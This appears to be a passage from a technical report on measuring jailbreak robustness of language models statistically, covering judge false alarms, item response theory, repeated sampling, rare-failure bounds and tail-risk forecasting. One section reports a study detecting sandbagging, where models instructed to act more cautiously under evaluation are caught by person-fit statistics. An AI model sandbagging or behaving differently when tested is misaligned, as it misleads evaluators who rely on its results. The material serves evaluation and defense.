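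Human checks take less work than one might expect, because a person needs to read only the flagged responses, and can stop checking a request once one of them is a real success. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts at each of 100 requests, the model never complies, and f is 0.5%. The judge will flag about 50 of the 10,000 responses. After each false alarm, the tester has to continue with the remaining attempts at that request, to avoid the artifact that flattened some of the original best-of-N curves. People also disagree about how to label responses (the three experts who did so for JailbreakBench agreed about 95% of the time), so the tester should write down the criteria first. To find successes that the judge missed, the tester also needs to check a random sample of the responses it didn't flag.

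A control set of responses known to be safe shows how often the judge raises false alarms. In Wan and colleagues' test, OpenAI's moderation tool wrongly flagged 34 responses from Llama-3, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. A control set of refusals would have revealed this problem. The set should also include the incoherent text, translations and off-topic answers that the attack produces, because a judge that handles plain refusals well may still misclassify these.

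To be confident that false alarms add no more than five percentage points to ASR@100, a tester needs a control set of about 5,800 safe responses, none of which the judge flags. This assumes that the false-alarm rate f is the same for every request. If the tester has 100 safe responses to each request, it is better to calculate ASR@100 directly on the control set. The result is the success rate the judge would produce for a model that never complied, and it remains valid even when false alarms cluster on a few requests.

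## Can a test separate the model's robustness from the difficulty of the request?

Suppose an attack succeeds on 5% of one developer's test requests and 10% of another's. The second developer's model may be less robust, or its testers may have picked requests that are easier to jailbreak. Exam boards face the same problem when two groups of students take different exams. They solve it with item response theory, which estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together from the table of right and wrong answers.

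For jailbreaks, the target model takes the place of the student, and an item is a request together with any attack that the tester applies to it. The simplest version is the one-parameter logistic model, which *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) traces to work by Rasch in 1960. Written for jailbreaks, it is

log(p / (1 − p)) = s − r

where s is the item's strength and r is the model's robustness. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, so each extra point of robustness divides those odds by about 2.7 on every item. (Papers usually model the chance of a safe response instead, and call r the ability and s the difficulty, but the formula is equivalent.)

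Take two models, C with a robustness of 1 and D with a robustness of 3, and three items.

| Item | Strength | p on Model C | p on Model D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 27% | 5% |
| 2 | 2 | 73% | 27% |
| 3 | 4 | 95% | 73% |

If testers try only items 1 and 2 on Model C and only items 2 and 3 on Model D, the average success rate is 50% for both. Because the items differ in strength, this average implies a robustness of 1 for Model C and 3 for Model D.

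This only works if all the strengths are on one scale. Adding 10 to every strength and every robustness leaves the probabilities unchanged, so whoever fits the statistical model has to set the zero point and the unit, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. If two tests share no items or target models, nobody can tell whether the first test had weaker items or more robust models.

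The two-parameter model adds a discrimination factor, a, for each item:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a (s − r)

With a = 2, item 2 would succeed 88% of the time on Model C and 12% on Model D. With a = 0.25, the rates would be 56% and 44%, so the item would hardly distinguish the models. A three-parameter version, which *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) also fits, adds a minimum success probability for each item, which accounts for lucky guesses on exams. In a jailbreak test, a judge's false alarms would create a similar minimum.

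The formula also shows which items are most informative. One attempt at an item provides information a²p(1 − p) about robustness, and the standard error of r is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With a = 1, an item with p = 50% provides 0.25 and an item with p = 0.1% provides 0.001, so one attempt at the first provides as much information as 250 attempts at the second. An adaptive test chooses the most informative item for its current estimate of r, updates the estimate after the response, and chooses again.

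The statistical model predicts p for every pair of item and target model, so a tester can look for exceptions. If item 1 succeeded in nine of ten attempts on Model D, where the prediction is 5%, Model D would have a specific weakness that its overall robustness doesn't explain. LSIRM places models and items on a shared map, where the distance between a model and an item also affects the predicted result.

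### Is robustness a single trait?

Three studies from 2026 apply these models to safety tests: *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues); *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues); and *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues). They mostly use harmful requests without an elaborate attack, so they measure ordinary refusal more than resistance to a determined attacker.

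| Study | Target models | Items | Responses per item from each model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 192 | 5,255, from eight benchmarks | 1, at temperature zero |
| Spagliardi and colleagues | 29 to 82 per benchmark | 100 to 11,435 in each of six benchmarks | 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 16, in 61 configurations | 315 prompts in each of 10 languages | 10 |

Giving each model a single robustness value makes sense only if models that resist one kind of request also tend to resist others. To check this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a two-parameter statistical model separately to each of eight benchmarks, then looked for common factors in the resulting ability estimates for 134 models. One factor explained 47% of the variance, and three explained 77%.

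The first factor is called refusal strictness. Models that did well on HarmBench also did well on SORRY-Bench, another list of harmful requests (correlation 0.89), but did badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which counts refusals of harmless requests. A developer could therefore raise a model's HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores by making it refuse more of everything. The second factor, truthfulness, combines TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, and the third, contextual harm, combines AdvBench with the medical benchmark Health-ORSC.

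AdvBench and HarmBench are both lists of harmful requests, so it is odd that they belong to different factors. Part of the reason may be that AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks scored by matching phrases, while all four benchmarks in the first factor used language models as judges. The factors may therefore partly reflect differences between judges, which the researchers could check by rescoring every response with the same judge. The third factor is also the least certain, since one of their statistical criteria favored two factors.

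Zhang and colleagues used one judge, GPT-5.2, and found that a single dimension dominated. In MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in 18 categories, it explained over seven times as much variance as the next largest dimension. In XSafety, another test set, the ratio was 3.3, barely above their cutoff of 3. So one robustness value may be adequate for harmful requests scored in one way, but not for a mixture of harmful requests, harmless requests and factual questions.

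### How few items are enough?

Adaptive testing can shorten a benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated item properties from three quarters of their models and tested the method on the rest. About ten adaptively chosen items, 97–99% fewer than in the full benchmarks, were enough to approximate the full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. The model rankings from ten items correlated with the full rankings at 0.92 to 0.94.

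Choosing items at random would achieve most of that saving. The error with ten adaptively chosen items was 18–34% lower than with ten random ones. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, a tester would need about 15 to 23 random items to do as well, which is still a cut of over 90%. With 50 items, random selection was as good as adaptive selection or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

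Spagliardi and colleagues measured how well a short test reproduced the full ranking of ten models left out of the fitting. The table shows how many adaptive items were needed to reach a rank correlation of 0.90, and how the same number of random items performed.

| Benchmark | Full size | Adaptive items | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
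| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | not reached by 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Using six of the 5,694 items shortens the test by 99.9%, but using 38 random items from the same benchmark shortens it by 99.3% and gave a correlation of 0.93. Adaptive selection did no better than random selection on HarmBench, and did worse in long tests on SafetyBench.

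Item properties also depend on the models used to estimate them, as Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge. An item that separates today's models may not separate models with a new kind of safety training. Even within one set of models, discrimination is hard to estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and picked the 25 AdvBench items with the highest discrimination in one half. Those items had only 28% as much discrimination in the other half. The figure rose to 68% when the researchers used prior assumptions to limit extreme estimates.

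Item response models can also make small differences between very safe models look large. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, but Spagliardi and colleagues estimated their abilities at between 1.19 and 6.06. If a model gives one unsafe response to 1,000 items, the 95% interval for its unsafe rate is about 0.003% to 0.56%. That interval is more than five points wide in log-odds, so the ranking at the very top is mostly guesswork.

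Another drawback of short adaptive tests for jailbreaks is that they favor items with p near 50%, whereas the growth of ASR@k depends on requests with p near zero. Ten well-chosen items might correctly rank two models' robustness to a single attempt, but they would provide almost no information about which is more robust to 1,000 attempts.

### Looking for results that don't fit

An unusual pattern of results can show that a model is sandbagging, the term researchers use when a model behaves differently because it is being tested. If a model complies with requests that most models refuse but refuses requests that most models comply with, its average can look normal even though the pattern is very unlikely at any level of robustness. A person-fit statistic measures how unlikely the pattern is.

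Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on 196 HarmBench items, using system prompts that told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They set the cutoff so that the statistic would mistakenly flag 10% of ordinary models.

| When the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged |
| --- | --- |
| Only in its weakest harm category | 28 of 31 |
| Only when a trigger phrase appeared | 29 of 30 |
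| On every item | 11 of 31 |

A model that is more cautious on every item is hard to catch this way because it looks the same as a more robust model. Comparing its estimated ability on 40 items with an earlier estimate caught 84% of these cases. The two tests together caught 94–97% of each kind of sandbagging.

The models sandbagged because they were instructed to in the prompt, and a model trained to hide its behavior could be harder to detect. The 10% false-alarm rate is also a problem if sandbagging is rare. If one model in 100 sandbagged, only about one in 12 of the models flagged by the person-fit test would actually be sandbagging.

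Zhang and colleagues looked for prompts that were unusually strong or weak in particular languages. They extended the two-parameter model with a general effect for each language, an extra strength for each prompt in each language, and an extra robustness for each model in each language. They set all of these terms to zero for English, the reference language. To keep the languages on one scale, they chose 40 anchor prompts that seemed to behave similarly in all ten languages.

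Safety training is often weaker in languages with less training data, but 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek, and two of the five from Claude. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of English responses were unsafe, compared with 12.3% in Bengali. Excluding responses in which Grok failed to understand the Bengali changed the rates by less than one percentage point, so those failures don't explain the gap.

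The extra-strength terms also helped reveal faults in the test. Native speakers who rated the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations found six severe mistranslations among the prompts with the most extreme values of these terms. In an average over all prompts, those would have been treated as ordinary results.

Ranking the configurations by estimated robustness instead of raw success rate moved 43% of them by at least ten places. Every configuration received the same prompts, so this doesn't mean the raw ranking was unfair. In the one-parameter model, the two rankings are always identical when all models are tested on the same items equally often. Some of the difference here arises because robustness is defined for English, while the raw rate averages over ten languages. Within each language, the two rankings agreed much more closely.

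Prediction on held-out data is a better test of what the model adds. When the researchers held out a random fifth of the data, their model gave a higher risk to an unsafe response than to a safe one 94% of the time, compared with 89% for the best simple baseline. When they held out a whole family of target models, their model scored 83%, while a plain table of each prompt's average in each language scored 86%.

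### What if the refusals are random?

In the example above, item 2 has a 27% chance of success on Model D. This could mean that each attempt at the item has a 27% chance of working. It could also mean that, among many items with a strength of 2, 27% always work on Model D and the rest never do, for reasons the formula leaves out. With one response per item, both cases would produce the same data, although ASR@k would differ, as it did for Models A and B.

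Repeated responses can tell these cases apart. With ten attempts per item, most items would have between one and five successes in the first case, while in the second every item would have either none or ten. To estimate how much of each is present, a tester can add a term e for each pair of item and model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a (s − r) + e

The spread of e measures misfit, and the variation between attempts at the same item measures randomness. A tester who collects only one response per item can't separate misfit from randomness.

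Of the three studies, only the one by Zhang and colleagues used repeated responses to each prompt in its fits, with about 1.9 million responses in total. They chose ten responses per prompt after a simulation in which a single trait determined every model's chance of responding safely. With one response per prompt, the main dimension explained only 24% of the variance in the simulated results, because random switches between safe and unsafe responses hid the pattern. It explained 73% with ten responses and more than 85% with thirty.

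The formula has no term for individual pairs of prompt and model. The root-mean-square difference between its predicted safe rates and the observed ones was 0.136. Roughly 9% of responses were unsafe, so if each observed rate comes from ten responses, chance alone would produce a root-mean-square difference of at most 0.09. The formula's poor fit must account for the rest, probably because some prompts work unusually well or badly on particular models.

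Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reduced the randomness by testing at temperature zero, but didn't remove it. When they collected responses from the same models again, the verdict for the median model changed on 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items and 25% of TruthfulQA items. TruthfulQA's scoring applies a cutoff to a similarity score, so small changes in wording can flip the verdict.

Temperature zero also changes what the test measures. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this can bias the average and make scores vary more between questions. Suppose greedy decoding turned every p above 0.5 into 1 and every other p into 0. In the Beta(0.4, 4) example, the average success rate would fall from 9.1% to 1.6%, and no number of repeats would reveal the error.

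Testers who have repeated results for each item don't have to reduce them to one yes or no. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* presents a method that fits item response models to probabilities as well as binary results. Even with repeats, item response models assume that results on different items are independent once robustness is taken into account. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that independence depends on more than whether a model remembers earlier items. For example, 50 items that use the same attack template may all succeed or fail together.

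### More requests or more repeats?

A tester who only wants the average success rate doesn't need an item response model, but still has to decide how to divide the attempts. Milletarì and Kundu's variance formula can guide this choice. It depends on B, the variance of p between requests, and W, the average of p(1 − p) within them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls them data variance and prediction variance. With n attempts at each of M requests, the variance of the measured average is

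(B + W/n) / M

For a Beta distribution with mean μ, B is μ(1 − μ)/(α + β + 1) and W is (α + β)B. In the Beta(0.4, 4) example, B is 0.015 and W is 0.067, which gives these standard errors.

| Requests | Attempts at each | Total attempts | Standard error (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.5 |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9 |

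Trying 1,000 different requests once each gives a smaller error than trying 100 requests ten times each, though both take 1,000 attempts. The error is also smaller than with unlimited attempts at 100 requests.

How much repeats help depends on the ratio of W to B. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured it for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem for each of two prompts. On about 80% of the problems, on average, all five of a model's runs passed or all five failed, which left little randomness for repeats to remove. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, compared with 57% in the Beta(0.4, 4) example. Plain harmful requests may be closer to the programming case, since most requests got the same label all 20 times with Larsen's four models.

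If 100 requests are each tried ten times, treating all 1,000 attempts as independent would give a standard error of 0.9 points instead of 1.5. Zhou and colleagues found that this mistake made intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems, but about twice as wide as necessary for performance on the same 99 problems. With intervals that allowed for new problems, 12 of the 15 neighboring pairs in their ranking were too close to tell which should rank higher.

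So far this assumes that a new request costs nothing beyond the attempt itself. In practice someone has to write it, check that it is really harmful, and perhaps adapt an attack to it. Zhou and colleagues give the best number of repeats as

n = √[(W/B) × (cost of a new request / cost of an attempt)]

If adding a new request takes as many resources as 100 attempts, the best n in the Beta(0.4, 4) example is about 21 attempts per request. Resources equal to 10,000 attempts would then allow 82 requests tried 21 times each, with a standard error of 1.5 points, or 99 requests tried once each, with a standard error of 2.9 points. If adding requests took no resources, the best plan would be to try 10,000 requests once each, with a standard error of 0.3 points.

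Repeated attempts also help when comparing two models on the same requests. Miller recommends analyzing the difference on each request, because a request that is easy to jailbreak on one model is often easy on the other, and that shared difficulty cancels out. Suppose both models follow the Beta(0.4, 4) distribution and their values of p have a correlation of 0.5. With one attempt per request, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by only 9%, because most of the variance comes from randomness in individual attempts. With ten attempts per request, the reduction is 35%.

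Adding more requests or repeats does not reduce the uncertainty from choosing a particular judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) used 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and found that the choice of judge was the largest source of variance. Using three judges with three wordings of the judging prompt, and no repeats, cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight repeats cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the cost.

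### When repeats are essential

To estimate ASR@k, a tester needs to know how p varies across requests, and one attempt per request can't show this. If the average p is 9.1%, trying 1,000 requests once each gives about 91 successes no matter how p is distributed among them.

Trying each request a second time gives some information about how much p varies between requests. On average, both attempts would succeed on 91 of the 1,000 requests if some requests always work and the rest never do, on 24 under the Beta(0.4, 4) distribution, and on 8 if every request has the same p. For their programming tests, Zhou and colleagues recommend a trial run with two or three attempts per problem to estimate B and W. Forecasting ASR@k at large k takes more attempts, because a request with a small p will usually have no successes in two or three.

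Finding out which requests are weak also takes repeated attempts. In test theory, reliability is the share of variance in measured scores that comes from real differences. For the success rates of individual requests with n attempts each, this share is B/(B + W/n), or n/(n + 4.4) in the Beta(0.4, 4) example. Reliability is 19% with one attempt per request, 69% with ten and 90% with 40.

Some requests need more repeats than others. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) start with a Beta distribution for each request's refusal probability and update it after every response. After r refusals in n attempts, a Beta(α, β) distribution becomes Beta(α + r, β + n − r). They then choose the request whose next attempt should most reduce uncertainty about the final result, such as the number of requests that the model refuses more than 95%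 of the time.

Researchers tested GPT-4o-mini on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and found that it refused most of them more than 95% of the time. But there was a 90% probability that it refused at least one request less than 2% of the time. Sampling one response per request could have shown that the model failed to refuse some requests, but not that it almost always failed to refuse one of them.

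With the 95% threshold, choosing requests adaptively was no better than trying them all equally often. Nearly every request needed many attempts, because with a uniform prior, ten refusals in a row leave only a 43% probability that the model refuses more than 95% of the time. With thresholds of 80% or lower, a few refusals settled most requests, and the adaptive method needed 54–84% fewer attempts. Kher and colleagues' Bayesian estimates remain valid when earlier results determine which request to try next, whereas standard confidence intervals assume that the tester fixed the number of attempts in advance.

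## What can a test say about failures too rare to observe?

Suppose a tester makes n attempts at a request and none of them succeeds. The estimate c/n is zero, but p could be small and the tester lucky. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, so the largest p that fits the result at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n log(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

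p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Attempts, none successful | Exact upper bound on p | 3/n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |

A clean run of 100 attempts is therefore compatible with a p of about 3%. At that p, an attacker who made another 100 attempts would succeed at least once 95% of the time. To show that an attacker with k attempts has less than a 5% chance, a tester needs about 58k clean attempts, or 5,800 for an attacker with 100. (The control set for a judge had to be the same size, because the calculation is the same.)

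Showing that p is below one in a million takes about three million attempts without a failure, and the judge has to be almost perfect too. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag about 3,000 of those responses, and a person would have to read them all.

The bound covers only what the tester sampled. If 100 randomly chosen requests get one attempt each and none succeeds, the average p over similar requests is below about 3%, but the model might still always answer 3% of them. If each of the 100 requests gets 100 attempts and none succeeds, the average p for those requests is below 0.03%. One of them could still have a p of 3%, and the model might still always answer up to 3% of untested requests.

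### Attempts to the first success

Reliability engineers often measure how long a part lasts before it fails. The equivalent for a language model is T, the number of attempts until the first successful jailbreak. If attempts are independent, T has a geometric distribution:

P(T = t) = (1 − p)^(t−1) p

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once. With p = 0.001, that average is 1,000 attempts, but the attacker has an even chance of succeeding within 693 and a 10% chance within 106.

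The hazard is the chance that attempt t succeeds, given that all the earlier ones failed. For a single request with independent attempts, the hazard is always p. Across a mixed set of requests, it falls with t, as in the beta-binomial model. It may rise if the attacker learns from each refusal.

*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses hazards to study AI agents that face a series of attack strategies in different languages. It fits a Cox model, a standard tool in medical research:

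h(s | x) = h₀(s) exp(βx)

Here the hazard h(s | x) is the chance that strategy s works after all the earlier ones have failed, and x describes the conditions, such as the language. Each harmful request has its own baseline hazard h₀, which can vary freely from one strategy to the next. The factor exp(β) is the ratio of the hazard in a given language to the hazard in English. If it were 1.5, a request that had failed with every earlier strategy would be 1.5 times as likely to succeed with the next one in that language as in English.

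Most tests stop before every request has succeeded. A request that fails in all 100 attempts gives a censored observation, meaning the tester knows only that T is greater than 100. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and survival analysis is the field that deals with it.

Leaving out the requests that never broke makes the model look less robust than it is. Suppose p is 0.1% on each of 1,000 requests, and each gets up to 100 attempts. About 95 requests will break, after 50 attempts on average. A tester who looks only at those 95 would estimate p as 1/50, or 2%, 20 times too high. Dividing the 95 successes by all the attempts, including about 90,500 on the requests that never broke, gives the correct estimate of 0.1%. The c/n shortcut makes the model look more robust than it is, because it sets p to zero for the unbroken requests.

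### A lower bound for each prompt

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, try to predict how many responses it takes to get the first unsafe one from a prompt that nobody has tested. They call this number, T, the time-to-unsafe-sampling. They can't observe T for a prompt whose probability p of an unsafe response is one in a million, so they predict a lower bound that T should reach on a chosen share of prompts, such as 90%.

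1. They sample 500 responses to each prompt in a training set, and fit a regression model that predicts the quantiles of T from the prompt. If the regression were perfect, its 10% quantile would be the right bound, because T would fall short of it 10% of the time.
2. For each prompt in a separate calibration set, they decide in advance on a maximum number of responses. Prompts that should last for many responses are expensive to test, so the method tests each prompt only with some probability and skips it otherwise. It chooses the probabilities to make the best use of a fixed budget.
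3. They estimate how often T falls short of each predicted quantile. A prompt that had a one-in-ten chance of being tested gets a weight of ten, to stand in for similar prompts that the method skipped.
4. They pick the highest quantile level at which the estimated shortfall is at most 10%, both there and at every lower level. If T falls short of the predicted 10% quantile on 17% of prompts, for example, they might have to use the predicted 5% quantile instead.

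A new prompt then gets its bound from the regression alone, without any further sampling.

The guarantee holds for any language model, however poor the regression, though a poor regression may give bounds too low to be useful. Attempts at the same prompt don't have to be independent. But new prompts must come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, and the maximum number of responses can't depend on the model's earlier responses. A tester may stop at the first unsafe response, but may not extend a run because the responses look promising.

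A finite calibration set also lowers the guaranteed coverage below 90%. With 20,000 calibration prompts and 95% certainty, the paper's formula subtracts about 3 percentage points if every weight is 1, and about 18 if the largest weight is 10.

Coverage is an average over prompts, so the bounds could be wrong for most prompts about one topic and still be right for 90% overall. Davidov and colleagues warn against picking out the prompts with the highest bounds and assuming that 90% of those bounds are right. But a developer who wanted to relax the safety checks on low-risk prompts would have to select prompts this way and rely on their bounds.

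In the main experiment, Llama 3.2 1B completed sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 99,442 sentences, and a classifier labelled the completions toxic or not. The experiment required about 30 million responses. Without calibration, the bounds were too cautious. A simpler calibration that ignored the prompt when setting the maximum gave invalid bounds at small budgets. The optimized method stayed close to 90% coverage at every budget, and its bounds rose as the budget grew. But toxic sentence completions are quite different from jailbreaks, and Davidov and colleagues treated the classifier's labels as correct.

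Even a perfect 90% lower bound on T is far below the typical T. If p is 0.001, the bound is about 106 attempts, while the average T is 1,000.

### What 100 samples add to three

Engineers run electronics at high temperatures or voltages so that faults appear sooner. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapts this idea to language models by repeating each prompt many times at several sampling temperatures. Four models answered 90 prompts from the AIR-BENCH safety benchmark, first three times each and then up to 100. The table shows the results for two of the models at temperature zero.

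| | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3N E4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety score, 3 responses per prompt | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| Harmful, 100 responses per prompt | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Harmful or not clearly refused | 1.7% | 19.5% |
| Harmful, not clearly refused, or gibberish | 7.8% | 19.5% |

Gemma and GPT-OSS look nearly equal in the short test, but in the long one Gemma gives 2.5 times as many bad responses as GPT-OSS by the broadest definition. By the other two definitions, the ratios are about 4 and 11. Most of Gemma's bad responses avoided the harmful request without openly refusing it, while most of GPT-OSS's were incoherent. The row for harmful responses alone is the most relevant for measuring jailbreaks.

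Broadwater attributes the contrast to the number of samples, but that can't be the main reason. A rate based on three responses per prompt is noisier than one based on 100, but it isn't lower on average. Applying the benchmark's scoring to the labels from the long test gives 0.924 for GPT-OSS and 0.876 for Gemma. Both are at least four standard errors below the scores from the short test, even if all 270 responses in that test count as independent. Something else, perhaps the labelling, must have differed between the two tests.

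A short test misses requests that succeed only occasionally. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) found no bad responses in three attempts for 82% of prompt-model pairs in a version of the study with about 225 prompts. With more samples, models with similar benchmark scores differed by up to a factor of two, and the model ranking changed.

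Both papers report that the estimates settle after roughly 20 to 50 samples per prompt. That is useful guidance for an average over many prompts, which depends mostly on common failures, but it doesn't apply to rare failures on a single request. If an attack has a 0.001 probability of success on each attempt, 50 attempts produce no success 95% of the time, so the estimate settles at zero.

Broadwater also multiplies the rates by the expected number of queries, which gives about 19,500 bad responses per 100,000 queries for Gemma and 7,800 for GPT-OSS. These figures would apply to queries like the test prompts. Most chatbot queries are harmless, so the numbers in ordinary use would be much lower.

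### Making rare responses common

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent each of 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak added, 10,000 times to each of five open models. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful response.

| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 responses at temperature 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
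| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 8-billion-parameter Llama had fewer broken requests than Qwen up to about 1,000 responses per request, and more after that. Some of the broken requests are probably false alarms, because the judge was the fine-tuned StrongREJECT classifier, and most of its flags were wrong in Schwinn and colleagues' test.

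Three million samples per request would cost too much for most testers. Importance sampling gets around this by sampling from an unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful responses much more often, and then correcting for the difference. Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by adding a vector to the model's internal activations that pushes it away from refusing. They then estimate p as the average, over responses x from the unsafe version, of

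[P_target(x) / P_unsafe(x)] × h(x)

where h(x) is 1 if the judge calls x harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose half of the unsafe version's responses are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them. Then p is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original model would take 10,000 attempts to produce one success on average, while the researchers could estimate probabilities of this size from 500 samples. Overall, their estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

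The method needs access to the model's weights, so a developer can use it but most outside testers can't. It can also miss harmful responses that the original model sometimes gives but the unsafe version almost never does.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that needs only the model's responses. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The tester scores responses by severity, keeps the prompts that produced the worst tenth, say, and generates new prompts near them, then repeats the process with a higher threshold. If four rounds each keep a tenth, the final event has a probability of 0.1^4, or one in 10,000.

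This works only if the score rises gradually toward the failure. It does for the very long and very repetitive responses that Eshra and colleagues measured, but a refusal may not show how close the model came to complying. Their probabilities are also for artificial prompts built from another model's vocabulary, and they say the results don't estimate how often failures happen in deployment.

### One persistent attacker or a million users

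A small p can cause harm when one attacker repeats a request thousands of times, or when millions of people each ask once. As in the example of Models A and B, two models can give a million people the same number of harmful answers and still differ greatly in how well they resist a persistent attacker.

To measure the risk from a persistent attacker, a tester needs to try each request many times. For the risk from a million users, one attempt at each request is enough, but the tester needs many different requests that resemble what people send.

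OpenAI has begun to measure the second kind of risk before it releases a model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) takes past conversations with users' identities removed, has the new model write the next response in each, and checks the responses for misbehavior. After release, the developer can compare the predicted rates with the actual rates. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, in tests with GPT-5 models the method correctly predicted 92% of the time whether error rates would rise or fall. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method as an addition to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

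As Eshra and colleagues point out, these simulations can't measure very rare events. If 100,000 simulated conversations contain no violation, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the violation rate, which still allows up to 30,000 violations in a billion conversations. Red-teaming can find rarer failures, but it doesn't show how often they would happen in ordinary use.

### Forecasting the worst of many requests

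Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in the Anthropic paper *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures in a large deployment from a small test in which none occurred. They start from each request's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behavior. For jailbreaks, this is p for one fixed wording. A request with an elicitation probability of 0.001 will probably look safe when tried once, but it is a thousand times as likely to produce the behavior as one with a probability of 0.000001.

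Jones and colleagues then ask what the highest elicitation probability among n requests will be. They use extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends toward one of three families of distributions. They assume that the Gumbel family applies here. They don't prove this, but motivate it by analogy with how a model's performance improves with more training.

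To use the theory, they convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. If the maximum score tends toward a Gumbel distribution, the share S of requests that score above a high value ψ follows

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. One request in n has a score above the point where S = 1/n, which is

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

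and converting this score back to a probability gives the forecast. As an example, suppose ψ rises by 0.5 with every tenfold increase in the number of requests.

| One request in | Elicitation probability of at least |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.02% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 4.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 15% |

A test that samples one response to each of 1,000 requests would almost certainly find no successful jailbreaks, but a deployment that receives a million requests would probably include one that succeeds about one time in seven.

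Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. For two Claude models and their base versions, they fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 requests and used it to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save money, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model.

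The forecast was off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. It was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, so the other 28% of forecasts must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell-curve method. Its average error fell by about 0.7 orders of magnitude when the test size increased from 100 to 1,000 requests.

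They also forecast aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one harmful response when every request in a deployment gets one response:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n)

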